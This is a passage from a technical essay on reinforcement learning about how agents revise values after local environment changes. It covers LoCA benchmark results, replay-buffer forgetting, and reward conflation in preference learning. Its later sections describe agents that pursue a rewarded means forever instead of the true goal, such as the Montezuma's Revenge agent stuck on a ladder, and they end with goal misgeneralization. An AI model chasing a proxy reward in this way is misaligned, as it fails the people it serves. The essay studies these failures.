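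The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The conjecture is that no method does substantially better as the conditions are allowed to involve more variables each. Most researchers in the field accept it, but it is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

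The construction is like a room with a huge number of keys, each of which opens one door at random from its own set. At any time, only the doors on a short list lead to a reward. The best key is the one whose set overlaps most with the list, so the room's value depends on all the keys. There are far fewer doors than keys, so a few changes can replace the list, but any key might be the best for the new one. An algorithm that could quickly find the room's new value each time would also solve a known matching problem about sets faster than the hypothesis allows. Papadimitriou and Peng then stack many copies of this construction to widen the gap between a good room and a bad one.

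The successor representation's fast update doesn't contradict this. When one reward changes, a single multiplication gives the key's new value, but only under the present policy. Papadimitriou and Peng require the value of the best policy, and finding that policy is the slow part, as the side room showed. Their proof also changes only transitions, and M can't be updated quickly for those, although their summary mentions changes in rewards as well. Prioritised sweeping is consistent with the theorem too. It finds the best policy, but its running time depends on how many states a change affects, and in the room of keys that is nearly all of them.

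A new window into the cellar is easier to handle than a jammed door because it only adds actions. For changes of this kind, Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose time per change depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. New actions can never lower the best value, so the algorithm can ignore small increases and revise each value only a limited number of times.

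Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. If an update can take nearly as long as solving the problem again, a complicated scheme for patching old values has little benefit. They suggest exploring more after each change and starting from scratch once that stops helping.

However, their theorem only weakly supports erasing what the agent has learned. It is about the amount of computation, and it assumes that the algorithm has a description of the task and of every change to it, so starting again means solving a known task again. An agent like RestartQ-UCB has no such description, so if it starts again, it has to walk down every hall a second time to collect the information. Experience is usually harder to get than computation, particularly for a robot or a service with real customers. In those cases, the theorem better supports discarding the values, keeping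 the model, and recomputing the values from it.

### Choosing a response

The episode counts in this table come from the key example and are for an agent that has already found the change. An agent with a model or separate rewards is also assumed to have dropped the outdated records at that point.

| What changed | What the agent stores | Response | Value afterwards | Cost of relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
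| One reward, and the old route is still the best | Future visits and separate rewards | Replace the reward estimate | Key correct at once | One number, but memory for every pair of states |
| One reward, and another known route is now better | Model | Replace the reward estimate and sweep backwards | Key correct after three updates | Little computation as a rule, nearly a full recomputation at worst |
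| A transition, such as a jammed door | Model | Replace the transition and sweep backwards | Key correct after a short sweep | The same |
| A transition, such as a jammed door | Future visits only | Keep walking to the door | Key stale, below half after 27 episodes | Repeated visits to the door |
| One reward on a route the agent still takes | Cached values | Selective restart, or long returns with no restart | Key partly corrected after one visit | Little experience, but the size of the correction is a guess |
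| Many things, in a small task | Cached values | Full restart | Key erased, correct after 22 episodes | Everything that was still valid |
| Many things, each by a small known amount | Cached values | Partial restart | Key raised slightly, then relearned | Fewer wasted visits to poor routes |
| An improvement where the agent never goes | Any of these | Scheduled full restart, or probing | Lamp raised to the maximum by a restart, unchanged by probing until a probe finds the reward | Regular exploration, whether or not anything has changed |

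## Testing whether the distant value was updated

An agent that keeps walking from the key to the chest will eventually recover from an empty chest, with or without a detector. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence that an update at the chest also changes the key's value. To test this, a designer has to keep the agent away from the key after the change and then observe what it chooses when it returns to the key.

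### The procedure and its control

Suppose a bench beside the key gives a reward of 0.3, and the agent has tried it often enough to know that. The test has four steps:

1. Train the agent until it takes the key and opens the chest in almost every episode.
2. Empty the chest.
3. Start every new episode at the chest, so that the agent finds it empty many times without passing the key, the hall or the door.
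4. Switch off learning, put the agent at the key, and record what it does and how much reward it gets.

If learning stayed on in step 4, the agent could correct the key's value by walking to the chest, and the test would measure how fast the agent relearns.

An agent with one-step updates and cached values fails this test. Step 3 lowers the chest's value to 0 and leaves the other three values at 1, so the agent takes the key and gets 0 instead of 0.3. Eligibility traces and whole-episode returns don't help, because each episode in step 3 contains only the chest.

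The control is a copy of the trained agent that goes through the same steps with a full chest. Agents that store what they learn in a neural network can forget the key by spending a long time elsewhere, and without the control this could look like a correction.

| Choice when the chest stayed full | Choice when the chest was emptied | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key | Bench | The correction reached the key |
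| Key | Key | The key's value is stale |
| Key | Wanders, or chooses at random | The agent lost its old knowledge, or corrected only part of it |
| Anything else | Any | The agent forgot during step 3, so the test is inconclusive |

An agent that erases everything after an alarm falls in the third row. It no longer has a stale value for the key, but it hasn't learned that the bench is better.

It also helps to train the agent in the whole house afterwards. If it still doesn't learn to prefer the bench, it probably can't adapt to any change, for example because its step size has shrunk to almost zero.

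### Rats, and people choosing between chains

Psychologists ran this kind of test on animals long before anyone ran it on programs. One such test, outcome devaluation, uses the lever-pressing rat described earlier. After training, the experimenter makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then lets the rat press the lever without delivering any food. Withholding the food serves the same purpose as switching off learning, because it keeps the rat from learning at the lever that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

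Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. Daw and colleagues discuss another result, in which devaluation after long training still reduced entries to the food compartment but no longer reduced lever presses. Only the action next to the food adjusted, much as the chest's value falls in step 3 but the door's does not.

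The effect of long training is less well established in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce this effect or similar habits.

Second-order conditioning is more like the key, because the animal learns about a signal that is never followed by food. The experimenter pairs one signal with food and then pairs a second signal with the first. Holland and Rescorla (1975) devalued the food after such training. The rats responded less to the first signal but about as much as before to the second. This is consistent with the second signal having a cached value of its own, although the rats might instead have learned a direct link between the signal and their response, without any estimate of value.

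Momennejad and colleagues' experiment on people, mentioned earlier in connection with the successor representation, has nearly the same design as the chest test. Participants learned two chains of states, then started from the middle of each one, so they could find out that the rewards or the links had changed without seeing the first states again. They then had to judge the first states. They did better when the rewards had changed than when the links had, so testing only whether they passed or failed after a reward change would have missed part of how they made the judgement.

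### The Local Change Adaptation set-up

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for reinforcement learning programs. It uses the environment described earlier with two end points, T1, whose reward falls from 4 to 1, and T2, whose reward is always 2. Every other reward is 0. Once the agent enters a zone around T1, it can leave only by ending the episode.

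The test has three phases:

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Where training episodes start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | Anywhere |

In phase 2, the zone keeps the agent from walking around and correcting the rest of its values. The agent also receives no signal that a new phase has begun.

In the first task, a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, the discount factor was 0.97, which is close enough to 1 that the small change in reward switches the best choice on most of the grid. At first, an agent that is a steps from T1 and b steps from T2 should go to T1 if 4 × 0.97ᵃ is more than 2 × 0.97ᵇ, which is true unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, it should go to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

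Van Seijen and colleagues originally evaluated the agent only in phase 3. They paused learning at intervals, started the agent about halfway between the end points, and measured the fraction of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is the sum of this fraction's shortfall from 1 at each test, multiplied by the number of training steps between tests. If an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and reaches T2 in none, then half, then all of its test episodes, its regret is 1,500. An agent that already learned in phase 2 that T2 is better has a regret of 0.

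Their results show why learning speed on a single task is a poor substitute. The table compares the regret of agents that learned the second task from scratch with that of agents that went through phases 1 and 2 first.

| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, a one-step model-free method | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ), λ = 0.95 | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Model with full replanning | 7,290 | 0 |
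| The same, with five times as many states to learn | 32,980 | 0 |
| Model that updates only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |

Sarsa(λ) and the model with the larger set of states look about equally good when they learn the task from scratch. After phase 2, the model chooses perfectly, while Sarsa(λ) still has to relearn most of its choices. The model's poor representation of the task slowed its learning but didn't stop it from adapting.

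Wan and colleagues revised the measure in 2022. They pointed out that the old one depended on the time limit and the starting area, and that in a random environment even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong place. More seriously, the amount of training needed in phase 3 reflects how fast the agent relearns from new visits, and many model-free methods relearn quickly. In the table above, the model that updates only the current state has small regret because it recovers quickly once it can move around.

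The revised test compares the agent's average reward with the best possible average in every phase, normally from starting points across the whole environment. An agent is adaptive if its average is close to the best in phases 1 and 2, and non-adaptive if it is close only in phase 1. If the agent never learns the first task, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 now checks whether the agent can learn the second task at all.

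### Three planners that learned equally well

Wan and colleagues applied the revised test to three planners on the grid, this time with a 25% chance that each action would be replaced by a random one. The planners had 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 50,000 in each later phase, and the results are averages over ten runs. All three learned a model and updated one stored value per step, and all three learned the first task about equally well. They differed in which value they updated and in what the model predicted:

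- The random-state planner has a one-step model and updates a state picked at random from the whole grid.
- The current-state planner has the same model but updates only the state the agent is in.
- The two-step planner picks states at random, but its model predicts the reward and position two steps ahead.

Only the random-state planner learned during phase 2 to go to T2. It recorded the new reward at T1 and kept updating states outside the zone, even though the agent never visited them, so the correction spread through the grid.

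The current-state planner recorded the same reward, which was enough to update the values outside the zone. It never updated them because the agent was always in the zone.

The failure of the two-step planner is less obvious. In the key example, a two-step model stores the total reward for unlocking the door and taking the next step, which is 0 + 1 = 1. Emptying the chest makes this entry wrong, but an agent that starts every episode at the chest never unlocks the door, so it never updates the entry. Planning with it still gives the door and the key a value of 1. The entry also assumes that the agent will take the same action as before on the second step. Two-step returns sped up the correction when the agent walked the row, but here a two-step model prevents it.

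Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same trade-off. Moving from a one-step to a five-step model reduced regret when learning from scratch from 42,980 to 34,510 but raised the LoCA regret from 1,680 to 34,770. Tuning for learning speed alone would therefore have selected the model that adapted worst of these.

Sarsa(λ) got more reward in phase 2 than the two planners that failed, although it hadn't adapted. It still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the failed planners mostly moved back and forth until time ran out and got 0.

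A likely reason is that they had corrected only part of their values. Suppose a state just inside the zone now has a value of 0.95, the first state outside has a stale value of 3.7 and the next one 3.6. A planner that looks one step ahead turns back at the edge of the zone, because 3.6 is more than 0.95. One step further out, it turns round again, because 3.7 is the highest value nearby. Sarsa(λ) stores a value for each action, and the action that leads into the zone still has its old high value, so the agent walks straight in. Comparing only the scores would therefore favour Sarsa(λ), even though it had learned nothing about T1 outside the zone.

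### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

The tests on neural networks cover methods that were prominent around 2020. One of them, MuZero, learns a model and uses it to search a few steps ahead. It had achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games. Van Seijen and colleagues tested a public reimplementation of MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom with the car almost stopped.

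MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240, which was better than Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 but still above the ideal of 0. Doubling the number of simulated searches per step made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues weren't sure why MuZero fell short, but Wan and colleagues later offered an explanation. When MuZero's search runs out of steps, it relies on a stored value function. MuZero trains that function on targets that it calculates at each visit and saves with the experience. In phase 2, the saved targets for states outside the zone don't change. If this explanation is right, recalculating old targets with the current model should help.

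PlaNet, which plans by searching through sequences of actions, couldn't learn the Mountain Car task, so the 2020 test was inconclusive for it. Wan and colleagues therefore tested it, along with DreamerV2, on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to hold its tip on one of two targets. Both programs take only images as input and train their models on examples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

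Wan and colleagues ran each program in two versions. One kept all its experience, and the other cleared its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither version of either program adapted in phase 2.

When DreamerV2 kept its old data, it overestimated the reward at T1 because its buffer was still full of examples from phase 1. It hadn't recovered even after much longer training in phase 3. When it cleared the buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but got the rest of the environment wrong, because the new buffer contained only experience from the zone and the network lost what it had learned elsewhere (catastrophic forgetting).

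The version with the cleared buffer is equivalent to an agent with a perfect change detector that deletes all old data. It cleared the buffer at the exact moment of the change but still failed, because it had no way to replace the valid data it had deleted.

Wan and colleagues sum up their results as four failure modes:

| Failure mode | Where it appeared | What goes wrong far from the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
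| Planning updates only the current state's value | Current-state planner, and probably MuZero | Values there never get an update |
| The model's predictions depend on the old policy | Two-step planner | Old rewards and choices stay built into the predictions |
| A large buffer keeps old data | PlaNet and DreamerV2 without clearing | The changed reward stays too high in the model |
| A small or cleared buffer, with a neural network | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with clearing | The model forgets rewards that are still valid |

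A larger buffer makes one of the last two problems worse, and a smaller buffer makes the other worse. Wan and colleagues avoided both with a version of Dyna (simulated updates from a learned model) that used a linear model. Each state shares parameters with only a few others, so training in one place does little damage elsewhere. This version came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 on Mountain Car, even when half of the car's actions were random. The neural-network version did not at any buffer size they tried, and with longer training it eventually forgot the reward at T2.

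### Forgetting only near the change

Both buffers failed, which suggests a forgetting rule based on where an experience came from as well as how old it is. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) built one in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When a new experience arrives and its neighbourhood already holds a set number of examples, the program deletes the oldest example from that neighbourhood. A new experience of an empty chest therefore replaces an old experience of a full one, while the data from the hall stays in the buffer.

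The program has to learn which states count as near. During an initial period of random actions, it trains a small network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. It then keeps that network fixed.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted in both test environments, while ordinary buffers of every size tested failed to stay close to the best reward. The buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 examples on Mountain Car, against 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and 25,600 against 1.8 million on an 8 × 8 grid. A common alternative, which keeps a random sample of everything seen so far, also failed.

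The grid results also show that when the test is run matters. Two large ordinary buffers came close to the best reward early in phase 2 and then got worse, so an early test would have passed agents that later failed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to old examples dropping out of the buffer. That can't fully explain it, because the largest buffer held all 1.8 million steps and never dropped anything. The share of examples from phase 1 still fell, to one in six by the end, so the model was trained on less and less data from T2.

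PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with a version of the local buffer. They learn from sequences rather than single steps, so the program deletes the old reward but can keep the sequence around it. In the key example, it would discard the chest's old reward of 1 and keep the fact that the door leads to the chest. DreamerV2 then correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas it predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

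This forgetting rule corrects a distant value without a change detector. It acts on the data used to learn a model, and the planner then computes the value from that model. If the rule were applied to a cached value for the key instead, that value would stay out of date until the agent returned to the key.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only changes in reward, in places that random actions could explore. If the connections between states changed too, the program's estimate of which states are near would become outdated. In the arm task, the agent needs about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and they expect longer distances to require better planning.

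### Using an alarm to choose what to relearn

The agent in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) groups states by the rewards it finds there and gives each group its own model. On the LoCA tasks it always ended up with three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. A classifier flags rewards that don't fit. When it flags one at T1, the agent deletes that group's data, retrains only that group's model, and keeps planning with all three models.

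Alver and colleagues report that this method adapted much faster than local forgetting in Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer. Keeping three complete models took about three times as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. Another version shares most of the network and gives each group its own reward output, which takes about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

They also made the test harder with two variants, one with noisy rewards and one where the zone around T1 becomes slippery as well. Neither is very demanding. The reward at T1 falls from an average of 4 to an average of 1, more than four standard deviations of the noise, so one or two samples are enough to notice the drop. In the slippery variant, the version that uses less compute still did well, even though it freezes the part of its network that predicts movement. Slipping inside a zone that the agent can't leave hardly affects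 whether it should enter, so this variant doesn't test whether an agent can update distant values after a change in transitions.

The detector might miss an empty chest. Alver and colleagues train it by attaching made-up rewards, which the agent has never seen, to known states and labelling them as anomalies. A reward of 1 at T1 is new to the agent, so the detector has a good chance of catching it. But the agent has seen a reward of 0 thousands of times in the hall and at the door, and nothing in the training marks 0 as abnormal at the chest.

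The reliability of the measured differences is also unclear, because Alver and colleagues give 20 or 10 runs beside their results but 5 in their description of the experiments. Grouping by reward suits LoCA particularly well, since the only change is to one of three reward levels.

### Newer world models

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed on LoCA, but both have successors, so these failures don't show how a current agent would do. Recent work mostly measures how fast an agent recovers from a change that affects everything it does.

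In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) used DreamerV3 to control a simulated walking figure, then doubled gravity or halved its motor strength. The detector is a CUSUM test on the model's prediction error, compared with its recent average so that ordinary learning doesn't set it off. After an alarm, the agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000 and keeps its networks. Yang compared this with making no change and with replacing the part of the model that predicts movement, and reports the average reward per episode over three runs.

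| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity doubled | Carry on | 268 | 256 |
| Gravity doubled | New movement model | 171 | 441 |
| Gravity doubled | Drop old data | 323 | 459 |
| Motors halved | Carry on | 172 | 173 |
| Motors halved | New movement model | 183 | 440 |
| Motors halved | Drop old data | 278 | 467 |

In these runs the response started at the known moment of the change. When Yang instead used the detector to trigger the response, it went off within 200 to 1,000 frames of the change in gravity, with no earlier false alarm, and the agent recovered just as well.

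Deleting all the old data worked here but failed on LoCA, probably because only the walking figure could replace what it deleted. It experiences the new gravity at every step, so it soon collects new data, whereas an agent in the zone around T1 can't replace its data about T2. Yang also found that deletion did harm when gravity rose by only half. The agent that kept its data returned to a reward of about 900, while the one that deleted it levelled off at about 716, because much of the old experience was still useful.

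These results all come from one task, and the three runs for each change started from the same trained agent. The experiment tests recovery after a change in transitions, so it provides no evidence about whether a new reward changes the agent's value estimate for a state it hasn't revisited.

*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adapts a world model to a new environment with only seconds of data, in tasks where the movement, the body or the reward may differ. The new environment has to come from a family that the designer knows beforehand. To test distant values this way, the designer would have to collect the data only near the change.

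According to the review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the LoCA results show that having a model and planning with it isn't enough for an agent to revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. The review also notes that LoCA restarts the agent after every episode and changes one reward in one place, so it doesn't test how an agent would adapt without restarts or to wider changes.

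### What a correct choice doesn't reveal

An agent that chooses the bench at the end of the chest test might have swept the correction back through a model, multiplied stored visits by a new reward, or used a covariance between the chest and the key. The designer can narrow this down by changing something else. The table shows the outcome for three kinds of agent in three versions of the test. In each version, the agent sees only the changed place before the test, and the bench gives a reward of 0.3.

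| What the agent stores | Chest empty | Door jammed, chest full | Chest empty, side room by the door gives 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached values | Takes the key, gets 0 | Takes the key, gets 0 | Takes the key, unlocks the door, gets 0 |
| Future visits and separate rewards | Sits on the bench, gets 0.3 | Takes the key, gets 0 | Sits on the bench, gets 0.3 |
| Model with full replanning | Sits on the bench, gets 0.3 | Sits on the bench, gets 0.3 | Takes the key, enters the side room, gets 0.6 |

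In the last column, scoring only the first choice would miss a mistake that shows up in the total reward. The agent with cached values correctly takes the key, but only because it still expects a reward from the chest.

Choices also show only which of two values is higher. After one empty chest, the selective restart described earlier lowers the key's value from 1 to about 0.67, although the correct value is 0. That agent would fail the test against a bench worth 0.3 and pass it against a bench worth 0.7. A designer can repeat the test with different benches to find the reward at which the agent switches, or read the stored value directly if the program allows it. The designer can also vary the distance, because an agent that passes with the key 4 steps from the chest may fail at 40.

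A wrong choice is also ambiguous, because an agent that still takes the key may not have updated the key's value, or may have updated it but come to favour the key for its own sake.

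## When the subgoal has become a reward in its own right

An agent can keep fetching the key after the chest has stopped giving a reward, even if all its stored values are up to date. The key may be rewarding in itself, or the agent may fetch it out of habit. Whether anything will ever stop the agent depends on where the key's value comes from.

| Where the key's worth sits | What happens to it after the chest fails | What would revise it |
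| --- | --- | --- |
| A cached value that the agent is still training | Falls from 1 to 0, with a delay | The TD error at the key, once the hall's value has moved |
| The agent's own reward function, which gives 0.3 for the key | Falls from 1.3 to 0.3 and stays there | Nothing inside the agent |
| A habit in a policy that stores no values | Fades slowly, or not at all | A better alternative that the agent still tries now and then |
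| Any of these, in a system whose weights no longer change | Stays as it was | Nothing, until someone retrains the system |

The earlier sections dealt mostly with the top row, where the value falls late but reaches 0 if the agent keeps learning and walking to the chest.

### A key that pays 0.3

Suppose again that the key carries an internal reward of 0.3, which the environment doesn't provide. While the chest is full, the key's value is 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.3. After the chest becomes empty, the value falls to 0.3, which is correct under the agent's own reward function. At that value, the TD error is 0.3 + 0 − 0.3 = 0, so the value stops changing.

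A detector on the key's internal reward receives 0.3 at every pick-up, before and after the change, so it detects nothing. A detector on the key's TD error receives the same short dip as it would for an ordinary key, and the zero errors that follow look like a full recovery.

If the bench beside the key gives a reward of 0.2, the agent still takes the key, because the key's value is 0.3, and it gives up 0.2 in every episode. None of the responses to an alarm helps. After a restart, the key's value falls from its maximum to 0.3 again. A backward sweep through a model and a sum over stored future visits also give 0.3. A more accurate calculation only makes the agent follow the faulty reward more closely.

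The loss grows if the agent can collect the internal reward repeatedly. Suppose it can drop the key and pick it up again in two steps, a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, and the agent maximises its internal reward per step. While the chest is full, walking the row earns 1.3 in four steps, or 0.325 per step, compared with 0.15 per step for dropping the key and picking it up. Once the chest is empty, walking the row earns only 0.075 per step, so the agent stays beside the key, repeatedly dropping it and picking it up, and wouldn't find out if someone refilled the chest.

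### How people's choices turn a means into a reward

An internal reward could come from the agent's own learning, through the two-step process that *On the origin of the reward function* describes. Designers can also create one by accident. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how this happens when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. Their paper is relevant to the key, although it is not about agents that rewrite their own rewards, because in both cases a means keeps its reward whether or not the end is still rewarded.

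In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain the choices. This treats each choice as a comparison of only the rewards inside the clips, but people also think about what would happen after a clip ends.

Suppose both clips start in the same room. One ends with the agent holding the key, the other with the agent on a bench that gives a reward of 0.3. A person who knows about the chest values these outcomes at 1 and 0.3. In the model of choice that Marklund and colleagues use, this person picks the key clip with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67%. From that rate, the program infers that holding the key gives 0.7 more reward than sitting on the bench, when it actually gives 0.3 less.

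Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people compare single steps that start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the program has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the program recovers a mixture of reward and value. They call such a mixture conflation. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V under the best policy if

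c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some c above 0, some k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the learned reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the program has mistaken value for reward completely.

### The three-state example

A small β sounds harmless, since the agent would still be working mostly for the true reward. Marklund and colleagues built a task with three states to show that it can be disastrous. With an end worth 20 and a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state, the task works like this:

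| State | True reward per step | What happens if the agent tries to move on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means 1 time in 100, otherwise stays |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the end |
| End | 20 | Returns to the common state |

The agent can also stay at the means for as long as it likes. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, the best possible average. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

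Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 1 to the means instead of −1. Staying there earns a learned reward of 1 per step, while a round trip earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.206 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

The error doesn't have to be that large. The appendix to the extended version, which Marklund and colleagues posted in 2025, gives a condition under which the agent gets stuck. With these numbers, that happens when the learned reward for the means exceeds about 0.198. Measured relative to the common state, the value of the means is 18.6 and the value of the end is 19.8, so mixing about 6% value into 94% true reward (β = 0.061) is enough to reach that level and turn the best policy into the worst.

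Their main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up at −1 if the end is valuable enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough. The proof's bounds on both are conservative. For β = 0.1 it requires an end worth more than 900, although the calculation above shows that 20 is enough. When the program has learned pure value, an end worth just over 1 is enough.

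The biggest problem for a change detector is that the agent never visits the end. If the end's reward fell from 20 to 0, or rose to 100, nothing the agent observes would change. Telling the agent the new reward would not change what it does. Even with an end worth 100, a round trip would earn a learned reward of 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, which is less than the 1 per step it earns by staying. The true reward doesn't help the detector either, because it is −1 at every step once the agent settles.

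Marklund and colleagues attribute the severity to two properties of the task. The agent can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay in or return to a valuable state whose reward is far below average. The version with the juggled key has the second property. The original key example lacks it because the agent takes the key only once per episode, so with an internal reward of 0.3 the agent loses at most 0.3 per episode.

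Their best real case comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the theory, but this is one agent in one game. They also give hypothetical examples, such as a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. The program might earn learned reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and nothing more once the patient is cured, so it would have a reason never to move on to longer exercises.

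The paper acknowledges that its theorem covers only the three-state task and that its definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards. It supports the claim that a small reward for a means to a goal can be very harmful in some environments, but it doesn't measure how common those environments are.

### Rewards for intermediate steps that disappear with the end

Some designers reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent learns faster when it gets feedback along the way. Whether the key stays attractive after the chest fails depends on how they design the bonus.

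Potential-based shaping, a 1999 method that Marklund and colleagues cite, later subtracts every bonus it gives. Suppose the agent gets 0.3 for picking up the key and loses 0.3 when the episode ends. While the chest is full, the key's value is 0.3 + 1 − 0.3 = 1. Once it is empty, the key's value is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The correction still has to travel back along the row, but the key ends up with the right value.

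Another method rewards each action by its advantage, which is its value minus that of the best available action. Marklund and colleagues report Knox and colleagues' finding that this preserves the best policy. With a full chest and a bench worth 0.3, taking the key has an advantage of 0 and sitting on the bench has one of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. No action earns a positive reward, so the agent has no reason to loop. But if the agent gets only these rewards, it still gets −0.7 for the bench and 0 for the key after the chest fails, so it keeps taking the key. The shaped agent recovers because it also receives the chest's true reward.

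Recent methods for training language models to use tools raise the same question. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a model to answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents, which can take dozens of searches before anyone can check the answer. Alongside the reward for a correct answer, they give credit for each tool call. A frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything found so far. If d is the remaining gap (the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus 0.1), then

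credit for a call = ln(d before the call ÷ d after it)

A call that halves the gap earns 0.69 and a call that adds nothing earns 0. The credits add up to ln(gap at the start ÷ gap at the end), so the model can't earn more by widening the gap and closing it again. This holds only approximately in the reported runs, where each call's credit is a weighted average over up to three calls.

TRACE is a partial example of a means with its own reward. The model can't accumulate credit by going in a loop, but the credit isn't subtracted at the end either, and it doesn't depend on whether a correct answer still earns anything. In each training step, Tao and colleagues compare eight attempts at the same question and score each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If only one attempt succeeds, it scores about 2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, they all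 score 0, but tool calls still earn credit. So if the checker stopped rewarding correct answers, training would still reinforce the searches that lead to them.

Three things limit the danger. The credit is given only during training. It depends on the correct answer, so updating that answer also updates the credit. And its weight is 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the outcome. When Tao and colleagues increased the weight, accuracy on a search benchmark rose from 33.6% to 35.6% and then fell to 31.1%, close to the 30.0% achieved with outcome rewards alone. They attribute the drop to the frozen model's estimates starting to outweigh the correctness of the answer. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

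### A habit with no values behind it

Some agents store no values at all. Suppose the agent has a single number θ for the choice between the key and the bench, and takes the key with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A policy-gradient method adjusts θ directly, in the direction that raises the average reward. On average, each episode moves θ by the learning rate times

p × (1 − p) × (reward after taking the key − reward after choosing the bench)

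If the bench gives 0.1, the difference is 0.9 while the chest is full, and p climbs towards 1. When the chest fails, the difference becomes −0.1, and at p = 0.99 the push is 0.99 × 0.01 × −0.1, or about −0.001. At p = 0.5, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

The push away from the key is weak because the agent rarely does anything but take it. In the simplest version of the method, each update is proportional to the reward the agent receives. In 99 episodes out of 100, the agent takes the key and gets 0, so θ doesn't change. The habit fades only in the remaining episode, when the agent sits on the bench and gets 0.1, which lowers θ by 0.099.

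| Probability of taking the key when the chest fails | Average push per episode | Episodes until the probability falls to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −0.009 | 130 |
| 0.99 | −0.001 | 1,080 |
| 0.999 | −0.0001 | 10,100 |

The last column assumes a learning rate of 1 and follows the average update, ignoring random variation around it. With each extra 9 in the probability, the habit takes roughly ten times longer to undo, so an agent that trained for a long time with a full chest adapts much more slowly.

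If the bench gives 0, the difference is 0 and so is the push on θ. The agent will keep taking the key for as long as it trains, because the useless walk carries no penalty. Many methods add a small entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices uncertain. With a common coefficient of 0.01, this bonus moves θ by about −0.0005 per episode at p = 0.99, even when the bench gives nothing. But it only pushes the choice towards 50–50, whichever action is better.

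A change detector could help here by prompting the designer to reset θ to 0, which makes both choices equally likely and gives the push its full strength. The agent would then learn to prefer the bench much sooner if the bench is worth 0.1, but would drift without settling on either choice if it is worth 0.

### Agents whose weights no longer change

After training a neural network, engineers usually fix its weights before putting it to use. The network may still contain an estimate of the key's value, and an engineer could calculate a TD error of −1 at the empty chest on every visit. But that error doesn't change the weights, so the agent's behaviour stays the same.

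Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested agents in this condition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained the agents in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, and picking up a key gave no reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

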